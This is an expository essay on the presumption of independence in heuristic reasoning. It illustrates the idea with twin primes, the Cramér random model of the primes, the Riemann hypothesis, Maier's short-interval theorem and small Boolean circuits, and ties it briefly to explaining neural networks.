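# When assuming independence fails: cases from number theory and physics, and what they imply for explaining neural networks

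## What does it mean to presume that two things are independent?

The presumption of independence is a rule for guessing the average of a product XY when we know the averages of X and Y and know of no link between them. We multiply the two averages and treat the result as provisional. Number theorists use this rule to guess how many primes of some special kind exist. Physicists treat the velocities of different molecules as unrelated so they can predict how a gas behaves without following every molecule. The exact answer is often out of reach, and the guess is often very good. When it is badly wrong, that is usually because X and Y were related.

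Such an estimate is deduced from the definition of the thing being estimated, with one doubtful step, the presumption of independence. It doesn't rely on measurements, such as counting primes up to some limit and extrapolating, or running a thousand simulations of the gas. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) is about that doubtful step. It comes from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the safety of AI systems. Christiano, Neyman and Xu want rules for this kind of reasoning that are as exact as the rules for proofs, and they report that they know of no method that meets their requirements.

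### Probabilities for facts that are already settled

Whether a particular number is prime is not a matter of chance. For example, 17 is prime and 18 is not. Probability applies when the number is picked at random. Exactly 78,498 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 are prime, so a number picked uniformly at random from that range has a 7.8% probability of being prime. According to the prime number theorem, the share of primes up to a large limit N is close to 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. This estimate is 7.2% for N = 1,000,000, and its relative error shrinks towards zero as N grows.

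Two events A and B are independent when the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Half of all whole numbers are even, a third are multiples of 3, and a sixth are both. These two properties are independent because a sixth is the product of a half and a third. If we presumed that being even and being a multiple of 4 were also independent, we would multiply a half by a quarter and conclude that an eighth of whole numbers are both. The true share is a quarter, because every multiple of 4 is even. Two events are positively correlated if they occur together more often than the product of their separate probabilities, and negatively correlated if they do so less often.

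If we presume that two quantities X and Y are independent, we can estimate E[XY] as E[X]E[Y], where E stands for the average. The difference E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] is the covariance of X and Y. The estimate is exact whenever the covariance is zero, which can happen even if X and Y are not independent.

Two things are conditionally independent if they are linked only through a third, so that they become independent once the third is taken as given. For example, a quarter of whole numbers are multiples of 4 and a sixth are multiples of 6. If these properties were independent, 1/24 of whole numbers would have both. The true share is 1/12, twice as much, because both properties require the number to be even. Among even numbers, half are multiples of 4, a third are multiples of 6, and a sixth are both, so the two properties are independent given that the number is even.

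### The basic rule and the advanced one

In 2012, the mathematician Terence Tao stated two heuristics for presuming independence, which Christiano and colleagues quote and adopt unchanged. His "basic heuristic" is to expect events with "no obvious reason to be strongly correlated to each other" to behave as if they were independent. His "advanced heuristic" is for events that are obviously correlated, but where nobody suspects any further correlation. It presumes that the events are independent given the known source of the correlation, so we can multiply their conditional probabilities. Both heuristics depend on what counts as "obvious", which neither defines.

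The 2022 formulation is about what the guesser knows. A guesser who has estimates for P(A) and P(B), but doesn't know how A and B are related, presumes they are independent, estimates P(A and B) as the product, and revises that estimate if they find a relation. The modest argument for this default is that someone who must give a number has no more reason to guess above the product than below it.

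Applying the rule repeatedly gives probabilities even for questions that involve no randomness. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input into a string of 256 bits. Either some 256-bit input produces all zeros or none does, but there are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, far too many to check. If the output bits behave like independent fair coins, a given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. If the outputs for different inputs are also independent, the probability that at least one is all zeros is 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶), which is almost exactly 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. This 63% describes the uncertainty of someone who has noticed no further structure in SHA-256.

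Christiano and colleagues also work through a case where the advanced heuristic corrects the basic one. They estimate the total weight of all the round trips that visit every point once in a network of n points joined by one-way links of different weights. As one step, they draw n links at random, heavier links more often, and need the probability that exactly one drawn link leaves each point and exactly one arrives at each point. Multiplying the probability of the "leaves" condition by that of the "arrives" condition worked well for many kinds of network, but it did worse than the crudest estimate available when a few links carried most of the weight. This happens because both conditions fail together if the same link is drawn twice. The correction is to presume independence only among draws without repeats, which means dividing the product by the probability of no repeat.

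The smallest possible network illustrates the repair. It has two points, with one link in each direction. The two links have equal weight, and we draw twice. Each condition holds with probability 1/2, and the probability of no repeat is also 1/2. Multiplying the probabilities of the two conditions gives 1/4. Dividing that by the probability of no repeat gives 1/2, which is the true probability that both conditions hold.

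### Twin primes, and pairs of neighbours

Twin primes are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13 or 17 and 19. A random whole number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is x + 2. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that both are prime. If we presume that the two events are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get about 1/ln²N, which gives an estimate of about N/ln²N twin prime pairs with x up to N.

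That number grows without limit as N does. If the pairs are also independent of one another, infinitely many of them occur with probability 1. This is an argument for the twin prime conjecture, which states that there are infinitely many such pairs.

A proof is harder to get than an estimate, because it has to rule out every link that could make the estimate wrong, including links nobody has thought of. The closest proved results allow a larger gap between the primes. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and a year later a collaboration that included Tao had lowered the bound to 246. It stayed there until 2026, when the statistician Su Weijie used an OpenAI model to lower it to 186. In *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, an interview that September with the Chinese science reporter 韩 (2026), Su said a proof of the twin prime conjecture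 itself was still a long way off.

The estimate N/ln²N can be wrong in two quite different ways, and the rest of the subject depends on keeping them apart.

One reason the formula's prediction can be wrong is chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100 it predicts a little over one twin pair. Finding none, or two or three, would not be surprising, just as a hundred flips of a coin with a 1% chance of heads might give no heads or several. The interval contains four pairs, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. Chance alone would produce four or more about one time in thirty.

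The other is defeasibility, which means that a further argument can overturn the estimate. Suppose we replace x + 2 with x + 1 and count the pairs of neighbouring numbers that are both prime. For a random x up to N, x and x + 1 are each prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the same steps give the same estimate of N/ln²N. That is about 5,200 pairs up to a million and, with probability 1, infinitely many in total. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

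The argument used the same steps that support the twin prime conjecture, yet it assigned probability 1 to a false statement, and bad luck does not explain the error. As Christiano and colleagues stress, the probabilities from such an argument measure only the uncertainty from chance, not the possibility that someone will later notice a link the argument missed. A heuristic estimate of 99.99% may therefore deserve much less confidence than that, and we cannot work out how much less from the calculation itself.

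An overturned estimate is still useful. In *ARC paper*, a summary of the paper, the AI safety researcher Jenner (2022) writes that normally someone shows a correlation the argument had ignored, which leads to a more sophisticated argument and perhaps a different conclusion. Accounting for even numbers lowers the estimated number of pairs of neighbouring primes from infinity to one, but it raises the estimate for twin primes, because if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is also odd and so twice as likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the twin-prime estimate by only about 30%.

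### When two gates share an input

It is hard to study the rule using primes because the true answer is often unknown. Christiano and colleagues suggest using Boolean circuits instead, which are networks of simple gates that take zeros and ones and output a zero or a one. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. The task is to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 if each input is a fair coin flip.

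Their example has three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and ends in an XOR gate that compares the outputs of two AND gates, A and B. Let h = z₁ XOR z₃. Setting A = h AND (z₁ OR z₂) and B = h AND (z₂ OR z₃) reproduces their numbers.

Now we presume independence at every gate. Each OR gate is 1 with probability 3/4 and h is 1 with probability 1/2, so each AND gate is 1 with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The final gate is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1, so we estimate that probability as (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. The circuit has only eight possible inputs, so we can easily check this estimate.

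| z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true value is 2/8, or 25%. The individual estimates for A and B, 3/8 each, are exactly right. The error comes entirely from the last step. A and B share the input h, so they tend to agree, and an XOR gate outputs 0 when its inputs agree.

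The advanced heuristic conditions on h. When h is 0, the output is 0. When h is 1, each AND gate is 1 with probability 3/4, and presuming independence from there gives an output of 1 with probability 3/8. Since h is 1 half the time, the new estimate is 3/16, or 12/64. This is much closer to the true value of 16/64 than the earlier estimate of 30/64.

But A and B also share z₂, and accounting for that makes the estimate worse. When h and z₂ are both 1, both AND gates are 1 and the output is 0. When h is 1 and z₂ is 0, A equals z₁ and B equals z₃. If we treat those two as independent coin flips, they differ half the time, and the estimate drops to 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 8/64. To get 16/64, we also have to notice that h is 1 exactly when z₁ and z₃ differ.

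So a valid argument can move an estimate away from the truth. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any method, however good. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, and the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that one of them is +1 rightly moves the guess to 1. But if the other two happen to be −1, the sum is −1, and the original guess of 0 was closer. As a result, someone who chooses which true facts to point out can usually steer the estimate.

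### Measuring what the smaller groups leave out

Conditioning on one shared input after another is manageable with three inputs. For larger systems it helps to have a number for the size of each link, and cumulants, written κ, supply one. The cumulant of a single variable is its average. For two variables it is the covariance:

κ(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]

In the circuit, A and B are both 1 on 16/64 of the inputs, while the product of their separate probabilities of being 1 is 9/64, so κ(A, B) = 7/64. Presuming independence means setting κ(A, B) to zero.

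With three variables, the cumulant is whatever remains of the average of the product after the single averages and the pairwise links have made their contributions:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − κ(X, Y)E[Z] − κ(X, Z)E[Y] − κ(Y, Z)E[X]

The joint cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) can be large even when every pair of variables is independent. Let X and Y be independent fair coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. Any two of the three are independent, so checking only pairs would reveal no dependence. But all three averages are zero and XYZ always equals 1, so κ(X, Y, Z) = 1.

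A natural way to extend the basic rule is to keep track of the cumulants that seem to matter and presume that the rest are zero. Christiano and colleagues built an estimator this way but judge it inadequate because it can give impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, κ(X, Y) and κ(Y, Z) are both 0.9, and nobody has worked out κ(X, Z). The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2κ(X, Z), or −1.2 + 2κ(X, Z). Setting κ(X, Z) to zero gives −1.2, which is impossible because the average of a square can't be negative. Christiano and colleagues think a better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the value that follows if X and Z are linked only through Y. The average is then 0.42, which is possible. This default is another use of the advanced heuristic. For links among larger groups of variables, they know of no equally good default that a computer could work out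 in reasonable time.

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is a far larger circuit. Christiano and colleagues hope to explain its behaviour by similar estimates, partly to judge the risk of rare failures and partly to notice when a network reaches a familiar answer by an unfamiliar mechanism. Anyone who tries this will have to presume that most of the links inside the network are zero. Mathematicians and physicists have long made presumptions of this kind, and their record shows how often these held and how people found out when they did not.

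## How well does a coin-flip model of the primes predict?

In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér proposed studying a random set in place of the primes. For every whole number n from 3 up, we flip a separate coin that lands heads with probability 1/ln n, and keep the numbers whose coins land heads. The coin for 1,000 has a 14% chance of heads and the coin for 1,000,000 has a 7% chance, so the random set thins out at the same rate as the primes. The set has no other structure, so knowing whether 1,001 is in it doesn't change the chance that 1,003 is.

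This is the Cramér model. It is useful because mathematicians can prove things about the random set that they can't prove about the primes. If the random set has some property with probability 1, mathematicians guess that the primes have it too.

The coin-flip model predicts how the gaps between consecutive primes are distributed. Just after a large prime p, each coin lands heads with probability close to 1/ln p, so the average gap is about ln p. The probability that a gap is more than t times the average is (1 − 1/ln p)^(t ln p), which is close to e^(−t). So about 37% of gaps should be longer than average, and about 5% should be more than three times the average. Soundararajan works through this prediction in *Small gaps between prime numbers*, along with two of its consequences, that some gaps should be arbitrarily large multiples of the average and others arbitrarily small fractions of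 it. Mathematicians proved the first consequence in the 1930s and the second in 2005, but they have not proved the full distribution.

The model also predicts the size of the record gaps between primes. In the model, the probability of a gap longer than c ln²n after n is about n^(−c). If c is greater than 1, these probabilities have a finite sum over all n, so with probability 1 such gaps eventually stop occurring, while if c is less than 1 they continue forever. The longest gap up to x should therefore be about ln²x. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) compares this prediction with tables of gaps up to 10¹⁸. Leaving aside the first few primes, the gap of 1,132 after 1,693,182,318,746,371 comes closest to the predicted record, at 92% of ln²x.

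The proven bounds on record gaps are much weaker than the model's ln²x prediction. OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes*, from September 2026, contains the best lower bound, which grows only slightly faster than ln x. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, Cramér derived an upper bound of a constant times √x ln x. For x = 10¹⁸, ln²x is about 1,700 and √x ln x is about 41 billion. The ln²x prediction may also be a little too low. Soundararajan gives at least 1.12 ln²x as the more likely value, a revision that stems from Helmut Maier's 1985 discovery that the model fails in short intervals.

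### Deriving the density instead of assuming it

Cramér assumed the density 1/ln n in his model. We can also try to derive it by assuming that divisibility by one prime is independent of divisibility by another. A composite x has a prime factor no larger than √x, so x is prime exactly when no prime up to √x divides it. One number in every p is a multiple of p. Under the independence assumption, the probability that x is prime is therefore the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p up to √x.

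In 1874 Franz Mertens proved that the product over primes up to a large limit z is close to e^(−γ)/ln z. Here γ is Euler's constant, about 0.5772, and e^(−γ) is about 0.5615. Since ln √x is half of ln x, setting z = √x gives

2e^(−γ)/ln x ≈ 1.123/ln x

The product overestimates the density of primes by 12%. Near a million, it gives 8.1%, while the true density is 7.2%. The error persists for larger numbers, with the ratio of the product to the true density approaching 1.123 instead of 1. Ekedahl's *Prime number heuristics* describes the estimate as close but wrong.

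The presumption of independence is exactly right for a few small primes. Among any 30 consecutive numbers, exactly 8 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and 30 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 8. The pattern of multiples of 2, 3 and 5 repeats every 30 numbers, and over a full cycle, divisibility by each is independent of divisibility by the others. But for the 168 primes up to 1,000, the cycle length has 416 digits, so the numbers up to a million cover only a tiny part of it. Ekedahl traces the error to the ends of the interval. The share of numbers up to n that are multiples of p is exactly 1/p only when p divides n, and with so many primes the small discrepancies add up.

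Christiano and colleagues take a different route and do get 1/ln x. They multiply (1 − 1/p) over all primes below x, not just those up to √x, and treat the result as an equation for the density. They state the outcome without the intermediate steps, which are short. Let d(x) be the product. Going from x to x + 1 multiplies it by (1 − 1/x) if x is prime and leaves it alone otherwise. Since x is prime with probability d(x), the average effect is

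d(x + 1) = d(x) × (1 − d(x)/x)

Taking reciprocals shows that 1/d(x) grows by approximately 1/x each time x increases by 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/x is ln x plus roughly a constant, so d(x) is approximately 1/ln x.

The answer is right, but the formula behind it is wrong. By Mertens's theorem, the product of (1 − 1/p) over the actual primes p below x is about 0.5615/ln x. Near a million that is 4.1%, little more than half the true density. The product is this low because it includes factors for primes above √x. If no prime up to √x divides x, then x is prime, so checking the larger primes rules out nothing more. Including them still halves the product, from about 1.123/ln x.

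The recurrence gives a good answer from a bad formula because it uses d(x) both as the product and as the frequency of primes. If there were too many primes early on, d would fall, later primes would become rarer, and the density would settle towards 1/ln x from any reasonable starting point. The actual primes have no such feedback, since their frequency is 1/ln x whatever the product is. That frequency implies that the product shrinks like a constant divided by ln x, but it doesn't determine the constant, which is 0.5615.

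Checking only the final answer would not reveal anything wrong with this argument, so its success is poor evidence for the independence it assumes. Another way to get the right density is to stop the product at x^0.5615, which is about 2,300 when x is a million. Ford (2020), in *Prime gaps, probabilistic models, etc*, calls this "Pólya's magic exponent". It works because the cutoff is chosen to make the constant equal 1.

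### Correcting the twin-prime estimate prime by prime

Taking ratios removes an error that is the same for every problem. Ekedahl suggests comparing the probability that n and n + 2 are both prime with the probability that two unrelated numbers of the same size are both prime. The product formula gets both probabilities wrong, but presumably by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. By the prime number theorem, the second probability is about 1/ln²n, and multiplying this by the ratio gives an estimate of the first.

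We can correct the coin-flip model's estimate for twin primes one prime at a time. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, so the prime 2 contributes a factor of 2. The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For n and n + 2 it is 1/3, because n must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, so the factor is (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any prime ℓ above 2, n must avoid two of the ℓ possible remainders, so the factor is (1 − 2/ℓ)/(1 − 1/ℓ)².

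| Prime | n and n + 2 both avoid it | Two unrelated numbers both avoid it | Factor | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 0.9375 | 1.406 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 0.972 | 1.367 |
| 11 | 9/11 | 100/121 | 0.99 | 1.354 |

The factors approach 1 so quickly that the product converges to about 1.3203. Number theorists write this as 2C₂, where C₂ ≈ 0.6602 is the twin prime constant. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published the formula in 1923, based on a different argument that was also unproved. The American Mathematical Society's article *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?* credits the probabilistic derivation to Frederick Lindemann, Lord Cherwell, who produced it after the Second World War.

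The estimate N/ln²N is too low because it gives every number up to N the same chance of being prime as N itself, and smaller numbers are prime more often. The Cramér model requires adding up 1/ln²n over all the numbers up to N, which raises the estimate for N = 1,000,000 from about 5,200 pairs to about 6,200. Multiplying that sum by 1.3203 gives the Hardy-Littlewood prediction.

| Twin prime pairs up to | Cramér model | Hardy-Littlewood | Actual |
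|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6,247 | 8,248 | 8,169 |
| 100 million | 333,530 | 440,368 | 440,312 |
| 10 billion | 20,761,135 | 27,411,417 | 27,412,679 |

The Cramér model is about 24% too low at all three sizes, and counting further will not close the gap. The corrected prediction is 1% too high at a million and off by 0.005% at 10 billion. If another link between n and n + 2 had a lasting effect of even 0.1%, it should have been visible by 10 billion.

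The same method works for other patterns, such as primes six apart. Since n and n + 6 leave the same remainder when divided by 3, the factor for 3 is 3/2 instead of 3/4. The factors for all other primes are the same as for twins, so pairs six apart should be twice as common as twins. There are 16,386 pairs six apart up to a million, compared with 8,169 twins.

In general, for a pattern of k numbers n + h₁, …, n + hₖ, we count how many different remainders the offsets h₁, …, hₖ leave on division by ℓ. If that number is ν(ℓ), the factor for ℓ is

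(1 − ν(ℓ)/ℓ) / (1 − 1/ℓ)^k

According to the Hardy-Littlewood prime-tuples conjecture, multiplying the Cramér prediction by all these factors gives the right count for every pattern, with a relative error that shrinks to zero as the range grows. If the offsets cover every possible remainder for some prime, that prime's factor is zero. This happens for n and n + 1, one of which is always even, and for n, n + 2 and n + 4, one of which is always a multiple of 3. For n, n + 2 and n + 6, the product of the factors is about 2.86, so the coin-flip estimate is too low by nearly a factor of three.

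Despite these errors, the model's prediction for the distribution of gaps holds if the prime-tuples conjecture is true. Banks and colleagues cite a theorem of Patrick Gallagher that, under this conjecture, the share of gaps longer than t times the average approaches e^(−t), as the model predicts. Some patterns are more common than the model predicts and others are rarer or impossible, but the differences average out. A model can therefore be wrong about nearly every individual pattern and still be right about a statistic that combines them.

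Nobody has proved the conjecture even for twin primes. In *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), Romyar Sharifi used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to lower the proven bound on prime gaps that occur infinitely often from 186 to 182, but the twin prime conjecture requires a bound of 2.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a statement about coin flips

The Möbius function μ(n) turns the factorisation of n into something like a coin flip. It is 0 if n is divisible by the square of a prime. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, μ(6) = +1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. About 61% of numbers have a nonzero value, and there is no obvious reason for +1 to be more common than −1.

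Suppose we add up N independent fair coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The sum averages zero. To find its typical size, we average its square. Each flip multiplied by itself gives 1, for a total of N, and each flip multiplied by a different one averages zero because the two are independent. The average square is therefore N, so the sum's typical distance from zero is about √N. A random walk of N steps usually ends about this far from its starting point.

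If the nonzero values of μ behaved like independent coin flips, their sum up to x, written M(x), would typically be about 0.78√x in size. Up to a million, there are 304,069 values of +1 and 303,857 of −1, so M(1,000,000) = 212, compared with a typical 780 for coin flips. Up to 100 million, the sum is 1,928, compared with 7,800. A random walk can easily be close to zero at any given point, so a single sum is weak evidence. The model should be judged by how large M(x) gets as x grows.

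The values of μ are not independent. If n is odd, then μ(2n) = −μ(n), because doubling adds one prime factor. The earlier value in each pair therefore determines the later one, and similar rules hold for 3, 5 and every other prime. The random-walk estimate relies on these links not adding up to a drift.

The Riemann hypothesis is about whether M(x) stays roughly as small as a random walk would. The Riemann zeta function ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, extended to complex numbers s for which the sum doesn't converge. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the values −2, −4, −6 and so on, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. These zeros affect how large M(x) gets because the reciprocal 1/ζ(s) is the sum of μ(n)/n^s. A zero with real part 0.6 would make M(x) repeatedly reach nearly x^0.6 in absolute value, much further than a random walk goes. The Riemann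 hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every exponent above 1/2, the absolute value of M(x) eventually stays smaller than x raised to that exponent.

Levent Alpöge released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20, 2026. The next day, the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library Mathlib certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So the coin-flip estimate has the right exponent. A sharper guess that once looked plausible, that M(x) never exceeds √x in size, is false.

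The Cramér model makes a similar prediction about the number of primes. Banks and colleagues note that, with probability 1, the size of the random set up to x differs from the sum of its probabilities by at most about √x (more precisely, by less than x raised to any fixed exponent above 1/2, once x is large enough). The same bound for the actual primes is also equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. For x = 1,000,000, the model predicts about 78,627 primes, with a standard deviation of about 270. The true count is 78,498, about 130 below the prediction.

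The proof also makes the error bound explicit. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is less than √x ln x/(8π) for all x from 2,657 on, which is 550 at a million. *黎曼猜想证明通过独立验证* (听雨, 2026) reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland has derived this bound in Lean from the new proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) states that Alpöge's library also proves the analogous statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in arithmetic progressions, such as those ending in 7. The coin-flip model predicts errors of about √x there too.

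This is a success for the presumption of independence, though not quite a successful forecast, because Riemann made his conjecture 77 years before Cramér's model and people had other reasons to believe it, including long computations of zeros. The agreement is also only in the exponent. Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, looked more closely at the size of the errors and found that the primes stay nearer to the prediction than coins would. In a weighted count where each prime p and each power of p counts as ln p, the average squared error up to X grows no faster than X, whereas for coins it would grow like X ln X.

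Brent also split the numbers up to a million into 100 equal intervals and compared the number of primes in each with the prediction. The counts matched so closely that independent coin flips would fit as well with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The coin-flip model therefore predicts more variation between intervals than the primes show. Twin primes also fit too closely, but by much less, with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

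### How many open problems have an argument like this?

Terence Tao, quoted in Schneider (2026), has remarked that random models let number theorists confidently predict the answers to many open problems that they have no clear way to prove. Christiano and colleagues examined a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that for more than 75% of the conjectures, they could find an argument from presumed independence that they themselves would find convincing. The Cramér model would justify about 30% of the conjectures, and a similar argument about whole-number solutions to equations would justify about 6%.

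The exceptions were mainly statements that need specialist knowledge even to assess, and the researchers guess that an expert could get above 90%. But they warn against taking any of these figures too seriously. The people who judged whether an argument was convincing also hoped to find one, and without a formal definition of a heuristic argument, they could not rule out their own bias. They also did not measure how often an equally convincing argument could be made for a false conclusion.

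We would need that last number to turn 75% into a success rate. Conjectures usually become famous because people believe them, so a list of famous conjectures underrepresents cases where a natural argument suggests the wrong answer.

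## Why did the model fail for primes in short intervals?

For about fifty years, number theorists trusted the Cramér model to predict how many primes lie in a short interval. They knew it was wrong about neighbouring numbers. *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes* (Pintz, 2007) recounts that they still expected it to be right about anything that involved many numbers at once.

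Near x, about one number in ln x is prime, so the interval from x to x + (ln x)^A should contain about (ln x)^(A−1) primes. For x = 10¹⁰⁰ and A = 3, that is about 53,000 primes among 12.2 million numbers. In the coin-flip model, the probability that a given interval of this length has 10% too many is below 10⁻¹¹¹. There are only about 10¹⁰⁰ possible starting points, so we shouldn't expect even one such excess. For larger x, we shouldn't expect even a 1% excess, and for still larger x, not even 0.1%. For any fixed A above 2, the model therefore predicts that the ratio of the actual count to the expected count approaches 1 as x grows, with no exceptional intervals. When A is 2 or less, the expected count is at most ln x, and chance alone would make some intervals far too full or too empty.

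In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the ratio does not approach 1 for any A above 1. For each such A, however large x gets, some intervals have too many primes by at least a fixed percentage, and others have too few by at least a fixed percentage. The model's prediction for A above 2 is therefore false.

### Counting the same primes by rows and by columns

Maier's proof counts the primes in a grid twice. In a small version of the grid, P = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, and each row contains the ten numbers after a multiple of 210: 211 to 220, then 421 to 430, then 631 to 640, and so on. Each column goes up in steps of 210, so column 2 contains only even numbers and column 3 only multiples of 3. Every number from 2 to 10 is a multiple of 2, 3, 5 or 7, so columns 2 to 10 contain no primes. Only column 1 (211, 421, 631, …) can contain primes.

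If divisibility by these four primes were independent within a row, we would expect 10 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 = 2.29 open columns. There is only one, so these rows contain on average 44% as many primes as other intervals of ten numbers.

The proof needs much longer rows. Soundararajan, in *The distribution of prime numbers*, explains the method, which goes as follows:

1. Let P be the product of the primes up to z, where z is a small fraction of ln x. P is then roughly e^z, which is a small power of x.
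2. For each multiple of P between x and 2x, write the next h numbers in a row, where h is a power of ln x. This gives about x/P rows.
3. Count the primes by rows. If every interval of length h contains about h/ln x primes, the grid contains about (x/P) × h/ln x.
4. Count them by columns. If the column number shares a factor with P, the column contains no primes. The primes divide evenly among the remaining possibilities, of which there are φ(P), the number of whole numbers up to P that share no factor with P. Each open column therefore contains about x/(φ(P) ln x) primes. If K of the h columns are open, the grid contains K times as many.
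5. Compare the totals. They agree only if K = h × φ(P)/P.

The fraction φ(P)/P is the product of (1 − 1/p) over the primes dividing P, so step 5 compares the number of open columns, K, with the estimate that assumes independence. If K is larger, the average row has more primes than predicted, so at least one row must too.

When h = z², K counts the numbers up to z² with no prime factor up to z. Each is either 1 or a prime between z and z², so K is about z²/(2 ln z). If we assume independence, Mertens's theorem gives an estimate of about 0.5615 z²/ln z. K is only about 89% of that, so the average row has about 11% fewer primes than the model predicts.

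This is the same discrepancy that made the product over primes up to √x overestimate the density of primes by 12%. That overestimate was a flaw in a derivation, and we could remove it by choosing a different cutoff. In short intervals, the discrepancy affects where the primes are, because a row just after a multiple of P has the same pattern of small prime factors as the numbers from 1 to h.

In slightly longer rows, K can rise above the independent estimate. If h = z^u with u between 2 and 3, the ratio of K to that estimate is e^γ(1 + ln(u − 1))/u, which rises from 0.89 at u = 2 to about 1.01 near u = 2.76. A. A. Buchstab worked out the general ratio in 1937. It keeps crossing 1 as u grows, though its largest deviations from 1 shrink very fast. For any A, we can choose a larger u with a ratio above 1 and cut the rows into pieces of length (ln x)^A. Some piece must then have at least the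 average excess of primes. The same argument with a ratio below 1 gives a piece with too few primes.

Pintz points out that someone could have predicted the failure decades earlier by combining Buchstab's result with a coin-flip model that excludes multiples of small primes. He also gives a simpler proof using facts about primes in arithmetic progressions that were known in 1918.

Step 4 was the hard part for Maier, because P grows with x. He had to choose P carefully to avoid "exceptional zeros", hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions very close to 1, which would make the columns uneven. Sutherland states that the library containing Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis also proves the analogous statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which rules out such zeros.

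### Every pair of primes looks independent

A variant by Soundararajan isolates the cause. Let P be the product of only the primes between (ln x)^0.9 and (ln x)/100, and let h = (ln x)^2.5. For very large x, the sum of 1/p over these primes is close to ln(10/9), so the product of (1 − 1/p) is close to 0.9. If independence held, about 90% of the columns would therefore be open.

To find the true share, start with all the columns, subtract the multiples of each prime, and add back the multiples of each pair of primes, which we subtracted twice:

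1 − 0.10536 + 0.00555 = 0.90019

The independent estimate next subtracts 0.00019 for column numbers divisible by three of the primes. But the product of three primes above (ln x)^0.9 exceeds (ln x)^2.7, which is larger than h, so no column number is a multiple of all three. The true share is therefore about 0.02% higher than the estimate.

Each prime divides the expected share of columns, and so does each pair of primes. Testing the primes two at a time would therefore reveal no dependence. The covariances are negligible, but each triple of primes p, q and r has a joint cumulant of about −1/(pqr), where independence requires zero. Although each of these cumulants is tiny, there are so many triples that together they produce an error that doesn't fade as x grows.

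Counting primes could not have revealed this excess, because (ln x)/100 exceeds (ln x)^0.9 only when ln x is above 10²⁰. Even at smaller sizes, random sampling would be a poor way to find Maier's intervals. Atle Selberg showed in 1943 that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, almost all intervals much longer than ln²x contain about the expected number of primes. Maier's rows all start at multiples of P, which are only one in every P numbers.

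The method also works outside the primes. Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley found similar irregularities among sums of two squares. Andrew Granville and Soundararajan then proved a general "uncertainty principle", which says that many sequences of this kind cannot be evenly spread in both short intervals and arithmetic progressions. The discrepancy can be much larger for patterns of several primes. *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (Pandey and Woo, 2023) extends Maier's theorem to patterns such as four equally spaced primes. Its argument multiplies by the ratio for open columns once for each prime in the pattern, so the discrepancy grows exponentially with the number of primes.

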